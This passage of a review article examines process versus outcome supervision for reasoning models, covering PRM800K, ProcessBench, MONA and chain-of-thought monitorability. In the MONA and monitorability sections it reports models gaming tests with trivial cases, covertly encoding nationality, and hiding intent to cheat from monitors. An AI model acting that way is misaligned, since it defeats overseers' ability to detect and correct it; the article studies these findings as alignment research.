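The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much data, but slightly the worst at picking answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach right answers through wrong steps. A PRM should give these solutions low scores, but doing so hurts its best-of-8 result if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on human labels detected the error in 38.2% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the one trained on the model judge's labels and 22.2% for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels.

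The differences at best-of-8 are too small to conclude much from, though. Simple majority voting got 66.2%, more than any of the three PRMs. In a later comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ten PRMs with very different training all scored between 60.0% and 60.8% at best-of-8. One trained on PRM800K's labels scored 60.0%, and another trained on the same solutions without any labels scored 60.1%. The Qwen comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the labeled solutions came from different models. Its automatic labels were on solutions by Qwen models, which also wrote the solutions in the best-of-8 test, while PRM800K contains only GPT-4's solutions.

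### Correct steps and promising steps

Monte Carlo labels did worst at finding errors because they measure a step's chance of leading to the right answer rather than whether the step itself is correct. Unlike correctness, that chance depends on the model that continues from the step.

A wrong step will usually get the label "correct" even if only one continuation in five repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer, because the chance that at least one of eight continuations does so is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. A right step will usually get the label "incorrect" if the problem is so hard that only one continuation in twenty succeeds, because all eight then fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

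Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used PRM800K's human labels as the standard for checking Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen models. The Monte Carlo labels agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. Larger models did not produce clearly better labels, which makes sense, because a more capable model also repairs more mistakes.

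### Does the first-error format favour PRM800K?

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them is trained for almost exactly the same task. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper when they explain why they ignore later steps. This overlap might have given the human labels an unfair advantage.

Ending the data at the first error probably explains little of the gap in Qwen's comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also cut their Monte Carlo data after the first step labelled incorrect. Overlap between training and test problems is also an unlikely explanation, since Zheng and colleagues removed any problems that appeared in both PRM800K and the test. Their PRM trained on human labels performed comparatively well on olympiad problems, which are harder than anything in its training data. Skywork-PRM-7B,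 another open PRM, scored higher on grade-school problems (70.8 against 68.2) but much lower on the hardest set (21.0 against 44.3).

A test with a different format would answer this question better. *PRMBench* (2025) has 83,456 step labels and covers finer types of error, but it is built from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench evaluation.

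The format doesn't capture recovery from mistakes, and recent models often correct themselves in the middle of a solution. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the first error as wrong when it scores PRMs on ProcessBench, but acknowledges that this may not match real reasoning.

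Gan and colleagues put recovery into the formula. Let $g_t$ be the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the probability that the step breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$ the probability that it repairs unsound reasoning. Then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

If repair is impossible, every $\beta_t$ is 0 and the final value is the product of the terms $1-\alpha_t$, which is OpenAI's scoring rule. Removing repair from their PRM lowered its score by 1.3 points on ProcessBench, but by 3.3 points when it guided a model's search for a solution. This fits the suspicion that ProcessBench penalizes PRMs too little for ignoring repair.

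Their results also reverse OpenAI's ranking. They trained one reward model on a fifth of PRM800K and another on answer labels alone, then used each to choose among solutions to MATH-500 by six newer models. The first averaged 69.1% and the second 73.9%. On solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, the one trained on PRM800K got 46.0%, below the 51.6% expected from picking at random. The comparison differs from the 2023 experiment because it used only part of the dataset and a model judge had filtered the answer labels. But it suggests that labels on GPT-4's short solutions from 2023 transfer poorly to models that reason differently. The step labels were still useful when combined with answer labels. On ProcessBench, training on step labels alone gave a score of 58.3, answer labels alone 56.2, and both together 65.8.

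### Better labels without people

Automatic labels improved quickly once researchers began to filter them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the model judge and the Monte Carlo method agreed about where the error was. This halved their 3 million samples and raised the ProcessBench score from 40.2 to 66.5. Their final PRMs scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The 7-billion-parameter version also beat majority voting when used to pick the best of eight solutions.

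Xie and colleagues corrected the labels instead. They used a language model to find continuations that had succeeded only by fixing the step being labeled, and counted these as failures. They then had the PRM revise labels that conflicted strongly with its predictions. With 128,000 solutions, these changes raised the PRM's score from 30.4 to 57.4, about the level reached with PRM800K. *GPRM* (2026) used a large Qwen model to insert errors and label them, and reached 75.8 with a 14-billion-parameter PRM.

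General reasoning models had already done better without any such training. Zheng and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, to find the first error, and it scored 87.9. When mathematicians or models write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker verifies every step mechanically, without human labels or a reward model.

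## Does judging steps make models safer?

The safety argument in "Let's Verify Step by Step" takes up two paragraphs near the end of the paper. It rests on four premises:

1. Rewarding steps that people approve of leads a model to reason in ways people can follow.
2. Rewarding outcomes invites a model to exploit them, because a good outcome is an imperfect sign that the model did what people wanted.
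3. Process supervision costs no performance.
4. These benefits may extend beyond mathematics, though Lightman and colleagues call this unknown.

Ought had worried that developers would drop process supervision if it reduced performance. An alignment tax is the performance lost by making a system safer. Because the PRM beat the ORM, Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. Their comparison doesn't include the cost of the human labels.

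### What the experiments tested

The team trained only reward models on the step labels, not the generator, despite the wording of OpenAI's announcement. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against the first premise.

Training a generator on these labels would probably have pushed it towards readable reasoning. Labelers rejected steps that they needed pencil and paper to check, so shorter steps would have received more reward. But readable steps may not show how the model reached its answer. A model could find an answer one way and write out a tidier derivation, and a labeler who judges only the written steps would approve it.

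A commenter on an AI safety forum objected in 2023 that the experiments concern capability and relate to safety only by analogy. The description is fair. The best reply is that a claim about the alignment tax is partly a claim about performance, and the experiments can test that part. A right answer from wrong reasoning is also arguably a small case of misalignment, and Lightman and colleagues call it "misaligned behavior". They cite DeepMind's 2022 study as evidence that process supervision reduces it, but their own test counts such answers as successes, so it provides no further evidence of a reduction. The claim that the method is safer therefore still rests on argument.

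### Grading steps, rewarding steps and approving actions

People use "process supervision" for practices with quite different safety properties. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* acknowledges that its author misunderstood what another researcher meant by the term until a 7,000-word comment thread cleared it up.

OpenAI's experiments graded steps for correctness and used the grades to choose among finished solutions. A developer could also use the grades as rewards during reinforcement learning. In a stricter approach, an overseer approves each action based on whether it looks like a good idea, regardless of how it turns out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025).

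Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards that follow,

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots,$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An early action therefore gets credit for any later reward it makes possible, even if no overseer would have approved of the plan. MONA trains the action on

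$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. If an action sets up a trick that only pays off three steps on, the later payoff no longer reinforces it.

In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored against those same tests. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject. It happened even though each step had its own reward. The MONA version used the same rewards but did not pass the code's score back to the test-writing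 step. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, but it did not do this under MONA. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still signalled nationality covertly. The monitor's penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the hiding.

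These are small, contrived settings. The team prompted the coding model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. But the results show that rewarding each step isn't enough to prevent reward hacking when earlier steps still get credit for later rewards.

The loan experiment is also a reason to worry about automated substitutes for human labels. When the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result after a frozen model finished the task, the hacking came back. Monte Carlo labels also come from letting a model finish the task, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out feedback of this type. PRM800K's human labels are closer to what they want, though its labelers knew the correct answer when they rated the steps.

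MONA has the clearest safety argument of any form of process supervision, but it can't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs of a test. Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, also expect it to have an alignment tax. They expect it to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, because the model gets no credit for good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

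### Reinforcement learning on answers

There is good evidence that models exploit outcome rewards. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training to make software tests pass, which found two exploits that worked in nearly all of its training environments. But a PRM is an imperfect proxy too, and a model under training may learn to write steps that the PRM scores highly but a mathematician wouldn't.

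DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave this as a reason for avoiding PRMs. The training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses rule-based rewards. A program compares a mathematical answer with the key or runs code against test cases, and a second reward covers the output format. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

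The method samples 16 solutions to each problem and gives solution $i$ the training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and only the reward for correctness counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each number applies to the whole solution. If one of the four right solutions solved x² = 4 by dividing 4 by 2, training reinforces that step as strongly as the sound algebra in the others. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Process supervision was meant to fix these weaknesses, but rewarding whole solutions worked very well despite them.

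DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also leads to reward hacking, and developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

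The 2023 ranking of PRMs over ORMs can stand, but it is a poor guide to whether step rewards have a negative alignment tax in reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues compared two learned reward models used to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek rejected both kinds for training on reasoning tasks and used the answer key instead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of reasoning models as relying heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning. Developers evidently thought that step rewards would have some drawback.

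R1-Zero also provides some evidence about readable reasoning. With rewards for answers and format only, its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, whereas process supervision was supposed to make reasoning readable without reducing performance. DeepSeek's reward model for harmlessness also scored the whole response, including the chain of thought.

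*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another explanation for R1's success: step rewards would have stopped the model from learning to correct itself. This is plausible for a PRM like OpenAI's, which can't reward correcting a mistake, but less convincing for the later PRMs that can.

### Are step labels necessary in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes need not be fundamentally harder than learning from steps. Their method takes solutions with only a total score and looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. It then trains on the inferred rewards as if someone had supplied them. With $N$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the error in predicting how well a new model $\pi$ will do is at most of the order of

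$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C$ measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new model takes some step in some situation and how often the data contains it. The surprise is that $C$ compares individual steps. A comparison of whole solutions can give a ratio exponentially larger, and researchers had thought that outcome supervision was stuck with it.

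The theorem allows for a large gap in practice. In this bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by eight, and $C$ is huge if the data lacks steps that the new model often takes. The theorem also assumes that the total score measures what people want. If the score comes from checking the answer, the inferred rewards will account for right answers, and a wrong step that happens to lead to one can get a high reward. So the result weakens the case for step labels as a way to get more right answers, but not as a way to get sound reasoning.

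Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards based on the chance of eventual success. They proved that rewarding a step by how much it changes this chance is optimal, while rewarding it by the chance after the step can mislead. A step that cuts the chance of success from 95% to 90% still scores 0.90 on the second measure.

### Where there is no answer key

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning later in 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the team trained a language model, the verifier, to look for problems in proofs. A further check, "meta-verification", filtered out problems that the verifier reported but that didn't exist. The proof-writing model learned to find and fix faults before submitting a proof, and the team then used extra computation to label harder proofs and improve the verifier.

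This brings back a trained model that judges reasoning, along with the repeated retraining that DeepSeek listed as a drawback of PRMs in the R1 project. The retraining is easier to justify when there is no answer key. But the new labels don't require human annotation, and OpenAI's safety argument relied on people endorsing the process. If a model grades the proofs, the argument holds only to the extent that the model's standards match those of mathematicians.

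Outside mathematics, the idea of checking steps has spread further than the evidence for a negative alignment tax. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues in support of a checker for answers about financial reports. Without access to the correct answer, the checker verifies the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each cited figure. It works at test time, so it is closer to OpenAI's use of a PRM to select solutions than to training on step rewards. Finance suits this approach because much of the reasoning is arithmetic.

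Legal reasoning is harder to judge step by step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical work on when process supervision is worth the investment, uses the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance. Process supervision would need a judgement on each of 12 steps of legal reasoning, while outcome supervision would need only the final verdict. An expert might well be unsure about several of the steps. The fourth premise remains open, and it would matter most in domains where both steps and outcomes are hard to judge.

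### Leaving the chain of thought alone

In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models, because it had found that a model penalised for revealing an intention to cheat can learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. Bowen Baker, a co-author of "Let's Verify Step by Step", was the first author of this research.

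This is consistent with the 2023 results. Penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat removes a warning that a monitor could have used, while marking a division as wrong mostly removes bad algebra. In 2023, OpenAI used a PRM to select among finished solutions. This puts no training pressure on the generator, so a developer could do it and still follow the 2025 advice.

However, the recommendations do conflict. In 2023, "Let's Verify Step by Step" listed as an advantage that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", and its authors wanted more developers to use it. The 2025 advice is to avoid strong direct rewards of that kind until researchers understand them better. Correctness is also not always a neutral standard, because OpenAI's labelers also rejected steps as unreasonable or poorly explained. A model trained hard on such judgements could learn to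 present its reasoning well instead of showing what it did. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for valid steps, style and inoffensive content among the pressures that might make a chain of thought less faithful to how the model reached its decision.

Training with light pressure on the chain of thought made models both more capable and better behaved, much as the 2023 argument would predict. Too much pressure led them to hide their intentions, and developers can't easily tell when that begins. *CoT Monitoring*, the paper accompanying OpenAI's advice, therefore suggests that developers may have to give up the gains from such training, a loss it calls a "monitorability tax."

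More recent work complicates the advice. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains chains of thought to be informative about what the model will do. For a prompt $X$, chain of thought $C$ and output $Y$, it rewards the conditional mutual information

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C),$$

which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. The training improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. This is direct optimisation of the chain of thought, but it rewards disclosure and doesn't specify which thoughts are acceptable. The risk in OpenAI's finding may therefore come less from training the reasoning as such than from penalising what it reveals.

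OpenAI has kept to its position. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space where training doesn't penalise a model's reasoning. Two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce how well monitors could predict behaviour from the reasoning, though the company warns that much larger runs might. This is modest evidence against the 2023 worry that outcome supervision produces reasoning people can't scrutinise.

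Avoiding pressure on the chain of thought also takes care in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for applying such pressure by mistake. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding this, and notes that OpenAI's models still seem quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave.

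### Did safety researchers ever agree on process supervision?

The paper by Korbak and colleagues started an argument about this history on an online forum in July 2025. One commenter recalled a consensus from a couple of years earlier that safety required favoring process-based reinforcement learning over outcome-based. The commenter quoted OpenAI's 2023 paper, DeepMind's 2022 study and a statement of Anthropic's views on safety, and argued that the idea had lost support mainly because training on outcomes worked better. The commenter concluded that developers will cross a safety line when capability depends on it, and that they might also ignore the advice to leave chains of thought alone.

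Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a senior author of both *MONA* and the paper under discussion, remembered it differently. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process-based training for safety reasons, because it would put pressure on the chain of thought. He thought perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had favoured it on safety grounds. He didn't know what had happened at Anthropic but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there. Another commenter similarly remembered that some safety researchers had tried to maintain such a position, but most had not.

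The quoted documents show that all three companies had published arguments for process supervision, but not how many staff agreed with them. Shah's account is one person's memory, and he was an outsider to OpenAI. If he is right, the view behind OpenAI's 2025 advice already had support inside the company when it published "Let's Verify Step by Step".

Shah still favoured process-based training. He said he would never have opposed outcome-based reinforcement learning on short tasks with checkable results, such as the mathematics problems in PRM800K. He was concerned about its use on long tasks whose results are hard to judge. He saw signs that developers would use it on those tasks too, but he did not consider the matter settled, since reasoning models had existed for only about a year.
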